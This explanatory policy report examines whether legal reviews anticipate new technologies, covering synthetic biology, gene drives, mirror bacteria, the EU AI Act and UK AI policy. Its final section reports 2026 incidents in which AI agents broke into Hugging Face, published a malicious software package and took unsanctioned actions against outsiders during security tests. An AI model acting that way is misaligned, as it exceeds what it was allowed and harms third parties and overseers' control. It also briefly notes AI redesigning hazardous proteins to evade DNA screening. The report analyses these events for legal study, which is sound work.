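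The second row of the table is less secure. The EPA's 1997 rule defines an intergeneric microbe by genetic material "originally isolated from" organisms of different genera. Its drafters assumed that every gene comes from some organism, but a designed gene has not been isolated from any. Carter and colleagues noticed this problem while considering ordinary synthetic DNA. The EPA had responded by updating its website summary to say that a synthesised gene makes a microbe intergeneric if the gene's sequence is not known in the microbe's own genus, but it had not changed the rule. Carter and colleagues thought that a court would probably defer to the agency's reading. The Supreme Court has since narrowed that kind of deference, so a company that objected would now have a better chance of success.

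Judging a product's risk once it is under review is harder. Regulators rely heavily on past experience with similar substances. The EPA, for example, exempted pest-resistance genes that breeders could move between compatible plants, partly because people and wildlife had long been exposed to them. A protein with no natural relative has no such history, so officials have to rely on tests and predictions from its structure.

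Product law also does little about people who don't intend to sell anything. The main check on them is that many companies that make DNA to order compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign some hazardous proteins so that the screening software missed them, and that an update caught most of the redesigned versions. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. Neither the framework nor the order legally required all suppliers to screen.

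### The Convention on Biological Diversity

An international review of the same technology dealt with future developments a little differently. The Convention on Biological Diversity is a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. Its member governments asked for a study of gaps and overlaps in international law on synthetic biology, and the secretariat published one in 2015. The study examined how the technology was covered by the convention, two agreements attached to it, and other treaties, including those on trade and biological weapons.

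Existing law turned out to cover most engineered organisms. The Cartagena Protocol, the convention's agreement on biosafety, applies to any "living modified organism" with a new combination of genetic material from modern biotechnology, and its definition of a living organism expressly includes viruses. A virus with an AI-written genome would probably qualify, even though the drafters finished the protocol in 2000. The protocol does not cover non-living parts and products, such as synthetic DNA in a tube.

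The study also raised a question about the Nagoya Protocol, the other attached agreement. Under the protocol, a company that uses a country's plants or microbes may owe that country a share of the benefits. It was unclear whether a company owed anything if it downloaded a gene's sequence and had the gene made from chemicals, without ever touching the plant. Governments agreed in 2022 to set up a system for sharing benefits from sequence data, and a fund opened in February 2025. Contributions are voluntary, so after ten years the gap is only partly closed.

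In 2018 the convention's members agreed that they needed regular horizon scanning, which the American reviewers had not arranged. In horizon scanning, experts look for new developments before these reach the market. The members set up a process for it in 2022, and in 2023 an expert group put the combination of AI and synthetic biology on its list of trends to assess. AI-designed proteins already existed by then, but the announcement of AI-written viruses was still two years away. The listing created no duties and the group could only advise, but it meant that diplomats were discussing the subject without waiting for an accident.

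### Foresight and follow-through

The failure on plants was almost entirely a failure to act. USDA described the gap in 2004 and still has not closed it in 2026, despite three proposed rules, two audits and an outside review. Better forecasting would have helped very little. Officials, companies and campaigners disagreed about whether unreviewed plants were dangerous enough to matter, and a list of options could not settle that disagreement.

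Further reviews did not settle the matter either. The Wilson Center's *The DNA of the U.S. Regulatory System*, a separate study of particular products, was blunter than Carter and colleagues' review. Todd Kuiken of the center called the system "not flexible enough" for technologies that change this quickly. By then the White House had begun updating the Coordinated Framework, and it published the result in 2017. The update clarified each agency's role, but that kind of update cannot give USDA a new trigger.

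The court case shows that a gap analysis can matter in an odd way. In American law, an agency that has recorded a weakness must give reasons before it adopts a rule that leaves the weakness in place. This gives official findings some force, but courts use it mainly to stop new rules. In this case, the court used it to remove the only rule that had narrowed the gap.

Foresight was the weaker part of the work on microbes and proteins. The team predicted a surge based on one busy year and a fuel industry that later shrank. It foresaw the ability to design proteins but chose not to examine it, which was reasonable for a study of near-term products. But it should have said how to follow up. The team suggested that a White House group track its three lesser issues, but for designed genes it wrote only that the regulatory system "must also adapt". It could have named an event that would reopen the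 question, such as the first published enzyme designed from scratch that worked inside a living cell. Officials could then have watched for that event without having to guess the year.

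## Gene drives and mirror bacteria: reviews written before the capability existed

In 2014, Carter and colleagues put off studying designed proteins because they thought scientists could not yet make them. In July of that year, ten other researchers examined the law on gene drives before anybody had shown that the proposed design worked in an animal. A decade later, a larger group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which still do not exist. The gene drive and mirror bacteria cases are the most direct evidence on whether people can check the law before a capability exists.

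An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but nearly all of them inherit a gene drive. The drive cuts the matching chromosome that lacks it, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across. Suppose 1% of the gene copies in a mosquito population carry a perfect drive that does the insects no harm, and the mosquitoes mate at random. The share of copies without the drive is squared each generation. After eight generations it is 0.99^256, or about 8%, so the drive has spread from 1% of copies to 92%. An ordinary gene with no advantage would still be at about 1%. Real drives would spread more slowly, because they often harm the animal and wild populations do not mix so evenly.

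The biologist Austin Burt had proposed such drives in 2003, but researchers struggled to make them cut DNA at the chosen place. CRISPR made that much easier. On 17 July 2014, *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) described how to build a drive with CRISPR. *Science* released the legal review, led by the MIT political scientist Kenneth Oye, on the same day. All four inventors co-wrote the review.

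### What the 2014 review found

Oye's team started from how a gene drive would work. A drive needs sexual reproduction, so it would not work in viruses or bacteria. It spreads over generations, so it might take over some insect populations within a year but would need centuries in people. Although nobody had yet released a drive, the team concluded from facts like these, and from workshops that January, that one could alter a wild population and cross borders unaided, without involving any known disease-causing organism. The exercise resembled a scenario stress test, except that it was based on a biological mechanism rather than a story.

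Several laws applied to gene drives but suited them badly. The FDA treated engineered DNA in an animal as a veterinary medicine, so a developer had to show that it was safe for the animal. A drive meant to wipe out invasive rats would probably fail that test. It was also unclear how the policy applied to insects, or how the powers of the USDA and the EPA fitted in. The Cartagena Protocol required governments to notify other countries of a release that might spread to them, but it set no standard for assessing the effects, and border controls would do little to stop mosquitoes.

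The security rules covered only listed pathogens and toxins, so they could miss a gene drive, which need not contain either. The Biological Weapons Convention is worded much more broadly, but the national rules implementing it relied on similar lists.

In a separate article, Oye wrote that gene drives "don't fit into any existing regulatory frames". This summarizes his team's findings well if "fit" means more than "fall under", because most of the environmental gaps were cases where existing rules covered gene drives but didn't suit them. The team could find these gaps because the inventors took part in the work.

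The team wanted the security rules to use a test of function instead of lists. Regulators would ask whether something could disrupt a biological component whose loss would harm people or other species. The rules would cover a drive that stopped a wild animal from reproducing, but not one that could spread only among engineered laboratory animals.

The review examined American and international law but not the law of any African country, even though its leading example of a benefit was eliminating malaria, which kills people mostly in Africa. *Malaria control* (2026), a SciDev.Net explainer published in November, still raised the question of who decides on gene drives there.

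### Twelve years later

In March 2015, only eight months after the review, two biologists in San Diego reported the first CRISPR drive in an animal, which spread a mutation through laboratory fruit flies. By the end of the year, other teams had built drives in two species of malaria mosquito. Regulators had changed nothing in the meantime. More than two dozen scientists, including the San Diego pair, agreed on laboratory precautions in the summer of 2015. The National Institutes of Health did not add containment rules specifically for gene drive research until 2024.

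Lawmakers had much longer to prepare for releases into the wild. *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found too little evidence to justify a release but supported further research. The Oxford ecologist Michael Bonsall told the British parliament that the report remarked on the field's "breath-taking" pace and called for ecological risk assessment before any authorisation. Scientists knew much less about how drives would affect ecosystems than about how to build them.

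| Gap named in 2014 | What changed | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear which US agency handles insects | In 2017 the FDA left products that reduce mosquito numbers to the EPA, and kept those that stop mosquitoes from passing on disease | Mostly, for mosquitoes |
| No international standard for assessing drives | In 2018 members of the biodiversity convention called for case-by-case assessment before release, and voluntary guidance followed in 2024 | Partly |
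| No rules on liability for damage across borders | A supplementary agreement took effect in 2018, but only for countries that joined it | Partly |
| Security rules limited to listed pathogens and toxins | A 2026 US policy judges federally funded research by its possible results | Doubtful for drives |

The gaps were real, and governments closed some of them before anyone released a gene drive. It is harder to show that the review influenced those changes. The FDA and the EPA divided their work after a long dispute in Florida over a company's modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. The 2026 policy came out of an argument about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the policy's main change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.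 Oye's team had asked for roughly the same change twelve years earlier.

The new wording may still leave gene drives out. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to work with a "biological agent", meaning a harmful microorganism or infectious material, including "other transmissible compositions of biological matter". A mosquito is not a microorganism. It can transmit a drive to other mosquitoes, but by inheritance rather than infection, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the policy covers drives.

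No one appears to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild by late 2026, so the feared harm has had no chance to occur and nobody can yet say how large the risk was. At a conference in June 2026, Tanzanian researchers presented drive-modified mosquitoes as a promising tool against malaria, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). Politics may matter more than any of the rules in the table. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government shut down a project that had just released modified mosquitoes carrying no gene drive, although the country's biosafety agency had approved the release.

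### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses the same form of each, with "left-handed" building blocks for proteins and "right-handed" ones for DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to recognise or destroy such a microbe.

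In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and invited others to find mistakes in it. Most of them had begun as sceptics, which makes the warning more persuasive. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that a few members of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

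The group put the capability at least a decade away, and the *Think Global Health* article gives a range of 10 to 30 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, November 2026) gives the same range. But these estimates assume roughly the present level of effort. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) write in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that a concerted programme costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might develop the capability sooner. They also report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the warning in 2025 and supported its main findings. The committee's support is useful confirmation because Relman had signed the warning himself.

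The warning was about the hazard and mostly did not cover the law. Nobody appears to have published a statute-by-statute review of mirror bacteria since, but a lawyer can already check whether some existing rules would apply to them. The EPA's rule on new microbes covers only intergeneric ones, which combine genetic material from different genera. A mirror copy of one known bacterium would contain nothing from another genus, so its maker could argue that the rule did not apply. The EPA would surely object, and it might treat the mirror molecules as new chemicals, but the rule's drafters clearly never considered the case.

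The Biological Weapons Convention has a different weakness. It bans biological agents, "whatever their origin or method of production", only when they have no peaceful justification. Johnson and Kraska (2020), in *Some Synthetic Biology May Not be Covered by the Biological Weapons Convention*, doubted that every synthetic weapon would count as biological, and noted that viruses were once a borderline case too. A mirror bacterium would probably count, because it is a microbe in any ordinary sense. But a company could make one for a peaceful purpose, such as manufacturing medicines, and an escape would be just as dangerous.

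### From warning to rule

Scientists, ethicists and security experts met in California and Paris in 2025 to discuss the warning, and scientists met in Manchester that September to discuss where to draw the limits. Cuéllar and colleagues wanted public and private funders to promise not to pay for the creation of mirror bacteria. The July 2026 US policy partly does what they wanted by barring federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which, according to a footnote, includes the "creation of mirror organisms".

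Without the footnote, it would be unclear whether the policy covers the first mirror bacterium, because the policy otherwise refers to enhancing an agent's harmful effects, and that bacterium would not be an enhanced version of anything dangerous. The footnote also shows that a government can write a rule for an organism that may be decades away. But the rule is narrow, because the policy leaves privately funded research to an interagency working group. According to the policy, stopping that research would take further legislation. Laboratories that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

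Adamala and colleagues had gone further, asking for a stop to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and for limits on some of the components a builder would need first, such as a complete mirror genome. A trigger based on components would cover people who make them for other reasons, whom a trigger based on the researcher's goal would not, but scientists have to agree which components matter.

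In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues wrote that the red lines for research on mirror bacteria were "not yet clear", and warned that some scientists might have an interest in protecting their own research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, suggests that experts define the advances needed to build mirror bacteria and set limits before the riskiest of them. The World Health Organization helps clarify what could fall outside those limits, stating in a question-and-answer document that mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine, are "not a focus of concern". In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (July 2026) judged that prevention was proving harder than people might expect. Lawmakers had similar trouble with the one-tonne trigger for nanomaterials.

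### What made early analysis possible

In both cases, people who wanted to build the technology described it publicly first. Esvelt's team published its design before demonstrating it, and some of the scientists who issued the 2024 warning gave up their own goal of creating mirror life. This was partly luck, because the San Diego biologists reported their flies only eight months after the gene drive review. If Esvelt's team had not published, the lawyers would probably have learned about CRISPR drives from a working one. Publishing an idea also doesn't ensure a prompt review of its risks. Scientists had discussed mirror life for years, and a few had mentioned its dangers, before anyone analyzed them thoroughly.

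Reviewers also understood each mechanism well enough to work out legally relevant facts. They knew that a gene drive would spread across borders by inheritance and that a mirror bacterium would not be on any list of pathogens. They did not need to know how many mosquitoes would die or how many people would fall ill.

The analysis of mirror bacteria was easier to act on than that of gene drives because building a mirror bacterium would require expensive components that hardly anyone needs for other purposes. A government can restrict those components without disrupting much other work. Any laboratory able to engineer insects, however, could in principle build a gene drive. Mirror bacteria also offer few benefits that scientists cannot get in other ways, whereas gene drives might save a great many lives. That probably explains why scientists soon favoured a ban on mirror bacteria but still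 argue about gene drives.

### How much of this carries over to AI

AI developers often have no design for a capability that a lawyer could review beforehand. They choose the training data, computing power and training method, then test the model to learn what it can do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of a text, and nobody wrote a procedure for addition. Given a few examples, the finished model could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a version one-thirteenth the size managed it only about half the time.

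Companies deliberately build and announce some AI capabilities, such as software that lets a model operate a computer or make payments, and lawyers could review these as Oye's team reviewed gene drives. Researchers at Stanford University argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities look gradual when testers give partial credit for nearly correct answers. If they are right, a developer may get some warning, but only if it tests for the right ability.

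Researchers understand only fragments of how a large model produces its answers, so they cannot deduce its future abilities as biologists deduced the spread of a gene drive. But they do know that software is easy to copy, crosses borders instantly, and can act in ways that lead to results no person intended. An analyst could construct the example of the agent in Leeds that rented its own servers from little more than these facts.

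Few developers can build the most advanced models at first, because training one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. European and Californian lawmakers rely on this when they set computing thresholds. But while a mirror genome has few other uses, one training run can produce the ability both to write medical software and to hack a hospital. Lawmakers can ban the whole run or attach conditions to it, but they cannot easily ban just one of the resulting abilities. The need for chips also limits access less once anybody can download a capable model.

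The July 2026 US policy on biological research reflects this difference. It names mirror organisms and rules out funding for them. For AI, it sets up a group to monitor developments but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Purely computational research remains allowed, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

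The policy's rule for unexpected results may suit AI better. A federally funded researcher whose work unexpectedly starts to meet the definition of dangerous research must halt it at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Regulators can write such a rule by describing the kinds of result that would be dangerous, without predicting which experiment will produce them. A similar duty for AI developers could cover abilities that appear unplanned in training. It would depend heavily on testing, because a model can have an ability for months before anyone gives it a task that reveals the ability, and by then the developer may have released the model to the public.

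## What AI reviews written before ChatGPT listed and missed

Several governments and scholars reviewed the law on AI in the three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most people had never used a general-purpose AI model at that point. These reviews are a useful test of whether legal gap analyses can anticipate risks, because we can compare what they listed with what AI systems could do soon afterwards.

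### Fifty gaps from 241 articles

Gutierrez's count of fifty gaps in US law comes from a systematic review he published in 2020. He searched four academic databases covering the hard and social sciences, found 5,240 candidate articles, and kept the 241 that helped answer his question. The oldest dated from 1976 and the newest from February 2018. He sorted the gaps into adapted versions of Bennett Moses's four categories and recorded whether an application of AI or an underlying method had caused each one.

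Gutierrez judged only 12% of the gaps to be novel. In his summary for Brookings, he gives a medical example. The FDA had tested high-risk devices through randomised trials, in which only some patients get the device. Such trials are hard to run on an algorithm that keeps learning from new patients, because the product in use next year will differ from the one in the trial.

His other examples were:

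- **Obsolete:** California has required insurers to give safe drivers a 20% discount since 1988. If cars drive themselves, their owners can earn the discount without driving a mile.
- **Covering too much:** a drunk person in Colorado who lets a fully autonomous car drive them home might be liable as an impaired driver if the car malfunctions and kills someone.
- **Uncertain:** the US defence department defined autonomous weapons in 2012 and maintained that it had none, but some scholars thought that several of its existing systems met the definition.

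The problems these reviews listed were real. In December 2022, for example, Congress let the FDA approve a device maker's plan for later changes together with the device, which solves part of the problem of algorithms that keep learning after approval.

Gutierrez counted future gaps as well as existing ones. In the insurance example, the discount loses its purpose only once many Californians own self-driving cars, and few did at the time. But companies were already testing these cars on public roads, so Gutierrez was predicting that a known machine would become common. All four examples also concern a machine with one main job.

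No article in the sample could have discussed a model like the one behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not publish its first GPT model until June 2018. Judged by what had already been published, Gutierrez can hardly be blamed for missing it. But the Pentagon's research agency had already demonstrated AI-aided hacking in 2016, with a contest in which computers found flaws in one another's software, and exploited and repaired them without human help. In February 2018 Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published a long report on malicious uses of AI that warned of automated hacking. The report came out in the last month of Gutierrez's search period and was not a journal article, so an academic database was a poor place to look for it.

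Gutierrez thought policymakers could solve even the novel problems by adapting existing policies. That was a reasonable conclusion about the fifty gaps, but it gave much less reason to feel reassured about AI in general.

### What a literature review inherits

A review of this kind lags behind technology because the literature it covers does. Suppose engineers demonstrate something in January 2015, and a law professor hears about it a year later, spends a year writing an article, and waits another year for a journal to print it. The article comes out in January 2018, in time for Gutierrez's search, and readers see his review in 2020. On those assumptions, the newest technology in the review is by then about five years old.

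The review's coverage also depends on what scholars find interesting. Brundage (2019), in the doctoral dissertation *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that understanding of AI's governance problems had advanced less than the technology. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that legal scholars had contributed little to the debate about regulating AI as a technology, as opposed to its particular applications. Computer scientists and technologists had dominated that debate.

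This probably helps explain why Gutierrez found that AI's applications caused legal gaps more often than its methods did, although his scheme allowed for both. If lawyers mostly write about driverless cars and medical software, a reviewer who codes their articles accurately will mostly find problems with those technologies. Better legal analysis could not have corrected this, because the articles Gutierrez needed were missing.

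Gutierrez's percentages also depend on how finely scholars have divided each topic. If twenty articles had each identified a different small ambiguity in the law on self-driving cars, novel gaps would have made up an even smaller share.

Later reviewers started from different lists of concerns. In *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, Omaar and Castro go through worries about AI one by one, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. They still think most of these concerns need no AI-specific regulation, so a reviewer can list newer risks without calling for new law. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar start with cyberattacks, misuse for bioweapons and loss of human control. They asked 24 American experts which measures would make such catastrophes less likely.

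These teams had different aims from Gutierrez, so the comparison is loose, but the lists seem to have changed mainly because the technology and the public debate had changed. A reviewer in 2018 could have shortened the delay by including technical reports and conference papers in the search and asking a few machine learning researchers what they expected to build next. Rerunning the search every year would also have helped, and would have taken a small fraction of the original work.

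### How the European Commission found its gaps

The European Commission examined the law more directly. Its White Paper on AI of February 2020, published with a report on safety and liability, identified five weaknesses in EU law:

1. AI systems can be so opaque that victims and regulators struggle to prove that anybody broke the law, for example by discriminating.
2. Product safety law covers products, and it was unclear whether that included software sold on its own. It generally did not cover services.
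3. The law concentrated on risks present when a product went on sale, but AI products can change afterwards through updates or learning.
4. Responsibility was unclear if somebody other than the producer added AI to a product later.
5. Officials had to think about safety more broadly, because a product could now become dangerous through a cyberattack or a lost connection.

These were good findings, and lawmakers acted on several of them outside the AI Act. The EU's 2023 regulation on product safety requires companies to consider how a product may learn and change, and its 2024 directive on liability for defective products expressly covers software.

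The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The impact assessment described problems such as risks to safety and fundamental rights, regulators without adequate powers, and a patchwork of national laws. It compared a voluntary label, separate laws for each sector, one law for high-risk systems only, and one law for all AI. The Commission preferred the law for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

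The Commission's proposal classified AI as high-risk based on its "intended purpose", the use that a provider described in its instructions and sales materials. The Commission took this idea from product safety law. The approach was reasonable because the same function can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Face recognition software, for example, might unlock its owner's phone or help police pick people out of a crowd. The proposal therefore listed high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and policing, and added AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

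Suppose a company sells a model that can answer letters, write computer code and rank job applicants, and says only that it is for "general assistance". The company has declared no high-risk purpose, so under the 2021 proposal it would have few duties beyond making sure people know they are dealing with a machine. A small firm then uses the model to build a program that sorts CVs. Hiring is on the list of high-risk uses, so the small firm has to meet all the requirements, including those on the quality of the training data. But it did not train the model and may have no way to inspect the data, while the company selling the model could meet that requirement but has no duty to.

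The drafters knew that their list would become outdated, so they let the Commission add high-risk uses within the eight areas. This power covered a new kind of hiring software, for example, but not a model with no particular use. Only Parliament and the Council could fill that gap.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

People noticed the omission well before ChatGPT. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, urged the Commission to cover systems with many purposes. That November the Slovenian government, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, added an article on general-purpose AI. It mostly exempted the original developer and made whoever put the system to a high-risk use responsible. In May 2022 France, the next chair, proposed instead that developers meet some of the high-risk requirements if others might use their systems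 in high-risk ways. The Council adopted a version of this on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, but had negotiated the text earlier.

The release then changed how much lawmakers cared. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation that also covers Brussels, describes the next two steps. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require providers of general-purpose systems to be open with the companies that built on them, except where the systems were open-source. Negotiators later added a category for the few most powerful models, which might pose systemic risks, and initially defined it by the amount of computing used in training. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024.

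Lawmakers made two corrections. The first, in the Council's text, was well advanced before ChatGPT's release. It was meant to fix a problem in the supply chain, where the firm with the CV program would be left alone with duties it could not meet. The second, the rules on systemic risk, came after the release and concerns dangers that may come from the model itself, whatever anyone builds with it.

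### Britain's plan to rely on existing regulators

In 2018 a House of Lords committee decided that existing regulation was sufficient for AI. It considered superintelligent machines but judged the real risks "far more mundane". The government's 2021 National AI Strategy acknowledged that leaving AI to separate regulators could produce contradictions and overlaps. It mostly discussed bias, transparency and jobs, but a section near the end proposed future work on potentially catastrophic risks.

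The policy paper that followed in July 2022, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, told existing regulators to apply a common set of principles with a light touch. They were to regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself" and focus on high-risk concerns instead of "hypothetical" ones. The paper left open whether the country needed a new body to oversee the whole system and anticipate future challenges.

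Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute warned that regulators lacked money and AI expertise and coordinated poorly. In 2023 Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee, predicted "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". His criticism was sharper because more money would not solve the problem he described. Even a well-funded medicines regulator would have no reason to examine a general-purpose model before somebody sold it for medical use.

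Ministers gradually accepted much of the criticism. In March 2023 they wrote that models like the one behind ChatGPT needed careful attention but that regulating them was "premature". That November they set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models and "minimise surprise" from sudden advances. By February 2024 they expected every country to eventually want some mandatory rules for highly capable general-purpose systems. Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but it still had no such law in January 2026.

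Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator for the development of the most advanced AI. They are not neutral, since Anderljung had led a well-known 2023 paper proposing such regulation. But the government's change of position supports their view that a plan based entirely on how AI is used was incomplete. The institute also partly met the need for anticipation identified in the 2022 paper, though it could test models only when companies agreed.

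### Was the use case to blame?

One explanation for the omissions is that reviewers divided AI into use cases, and a model with no fixed use fit none of them. The other is that reviewers did a reasonable job with what was known, found real gaps, and left lawmakers enough time to add the rest. The dates help distinguish between these explanations.

| Review | General-purpose models at the time | Was the omission avoidable? |
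|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez, literature up to February 2018 | OpenAI had not yet published its first GPT model | Hardly |
| EU White Paper, February 2020 | GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, had been public for months | Perhaps |
| EU proposal, April 2021 | Selected developers had been building products on GPT-3 for about ten months | Yes |
| UK policy paper, July 2022 | Any developer in a supported country could pay to use GPT-3, and programmers were buying AI coding assistants | Yes |

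Organizing by use case is therefore a poor explanation for what Gutierrez missed and a better one for what the European proposal missed. Newspapers had covered GPT-3 by 2021, so the Commission's drafters could have known about it. But their proposal classified dangerous systems by purpose and had no category for a product marketed for general use.

In Britain, ministers' instructions seem to have mattered at least as much as the method of review. The government's 2021 strategy mentioned catastrophic risks, but in its 2022 plan the government told regulators to spend their time on other things. A team that worked from capabilities would have had the same trouble if ministers had told it to ignore anything hypothetical.

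*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and two others, 2025) gives evidence for both explanations. It distinguishes predictive AI, which developers build for one task such as scoring loan applications, from generative AI, which developers train on broad data with no single task in mind. Many existing rules rest on the unstated assumption that AI is predictive. An audit of a loan-scoring program has an obvious target, because the auditor can compare its predictions with what borrowers did. The audit also has clear limits, and another auditor can repeat it. An auditor of a general-purpose model has no single task to check, and the results may change when a customer adjusts the model or words a request differently.

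Wang and Barocas nevertheless want lawmakers to keep regulating uses and their effects. Generative AI can write children's stories, legal documents and software, and each raises different concerns. Wang and Barocas describe rules that cover all of these uses as broad but shallow. Such rules have to leave out the details that make each use risky, and they tend to rely on technical measures such as model size or computing power, which are easy to define but are poor indicators of harm.

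Their argument is persuasive for harms that depend on what a customer does with a model. A biased CV program hurts applicants because an employer uses it, and employment law is a good place to deal with that. The argument is less persuasive for harms a model causes before it has any customers. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a review of every commercial use of AI would have missed this. A review needs to cover both kinds of harm, as EU regulation now does.

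The original review also deserves less credit for the correction than the more generous explanation suggests. Campaigners, national governments and members of Parliament added general-purpose models, and they had time to do so because the legislative process happened to be slow. If the EU had passed the Act within 18 months of the proposal, it would have finished by October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. The Act might still have contained something like the French text, but probably not the rules on systemic risk, and the Commission could not have used its power over the list to add them.

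Adding the models late also left faults in the Act. For example, the definition of a "serious incident" was not adapted to them, which made it doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach.

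## Does generally worded law reach AI agents?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal missed general-purpose models because it listed particular uses. Older, more general laws, such as a ban on breaking into computers or a duty to take reasonable care, have no such list and apply to technologies that lawmakers never imagined. If laws like these work well enough, it matters less whether reviewers can anticipate new capabilities.

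AI agents are a good test, because they came into wide use only after legislators and judges had made most of the law that now applies to them. In *Agentic AI Is New—But We Already Have the Tools to Regulate It*, Earl, Engrav and Ahuja call it a "fool's errand" to write new law for every advance in AI. They want legislators and regulators to work out how existing laws apply. This can be hard because many of those laws depend on what a person knew, meant or could foresee, and an agent can do damage that no person chose.

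### What the agents did in 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had deliberately weakened their usual refusals for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from August, describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it eventually found four incidents, the earliest from January 2026. In each, a Claude model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

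Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access for a security exercise, which it ran 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says human vigilance narrowly prevented harm in some cases.

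All these agents were doing security exercises with some of their normal safeguards off, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use. But nobody had told the agents to attack these particular outsiders, which makes the incidents useful for testing the law.

### Breaking in without meaning to

Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who uses a computer to access programs or data commits an offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), written two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that anybody had that intent. It identifies a possible gap in the Act, which may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that then does harm. Section 3 covers people who are reckless about damaging a computer, but they too must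 know that their actions are unauthorised.

The Act's general wording is of limited help in applying it to AI agents. The word "computer" has covered every kind of computer invented since 1990, but the mental element depends on whoever breaks in having a mind that a court can examine.

American law has much the same difficulty. Most federal crimes require that the defendant acted knowingly, which, according to Just Security, means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, look for a solution in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. One provision covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They suggest a company might be reckless if it runs a very capable hacking model with the safeguards off and some connection to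 the outside. But in the words they quote, recklessness applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company meant to get into somebody's computer.

Their two precedents don't close that gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose program had spread by itself through university, government and military computers. He had not meant to do so much damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge let car owners sue over a remote software update that caused damage, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

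Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) discusses when people might be liable for hacking by AI agents. A person who orders an agent to hack is guilty, as they would be with any other tool. If someone gives a vague goal to an agent they know can hack, the outcome may depend on how predictable the break-in was. If neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated what the agent did, intent becomes very hard to prove. Courts can treat "wilful blindness", or deliberately avoiding the truth, as knowledge, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to investigate.

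OpenAI's case is hard to classify. In its August account, OpenAI says that staff had noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. American courts disagree about whether they may combine what different employees knew. Even if they may, knowing that an agent has reached the internet does not amount to knowing that other agents will break into a company six weeks later.

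### Suing instead of prosecuting

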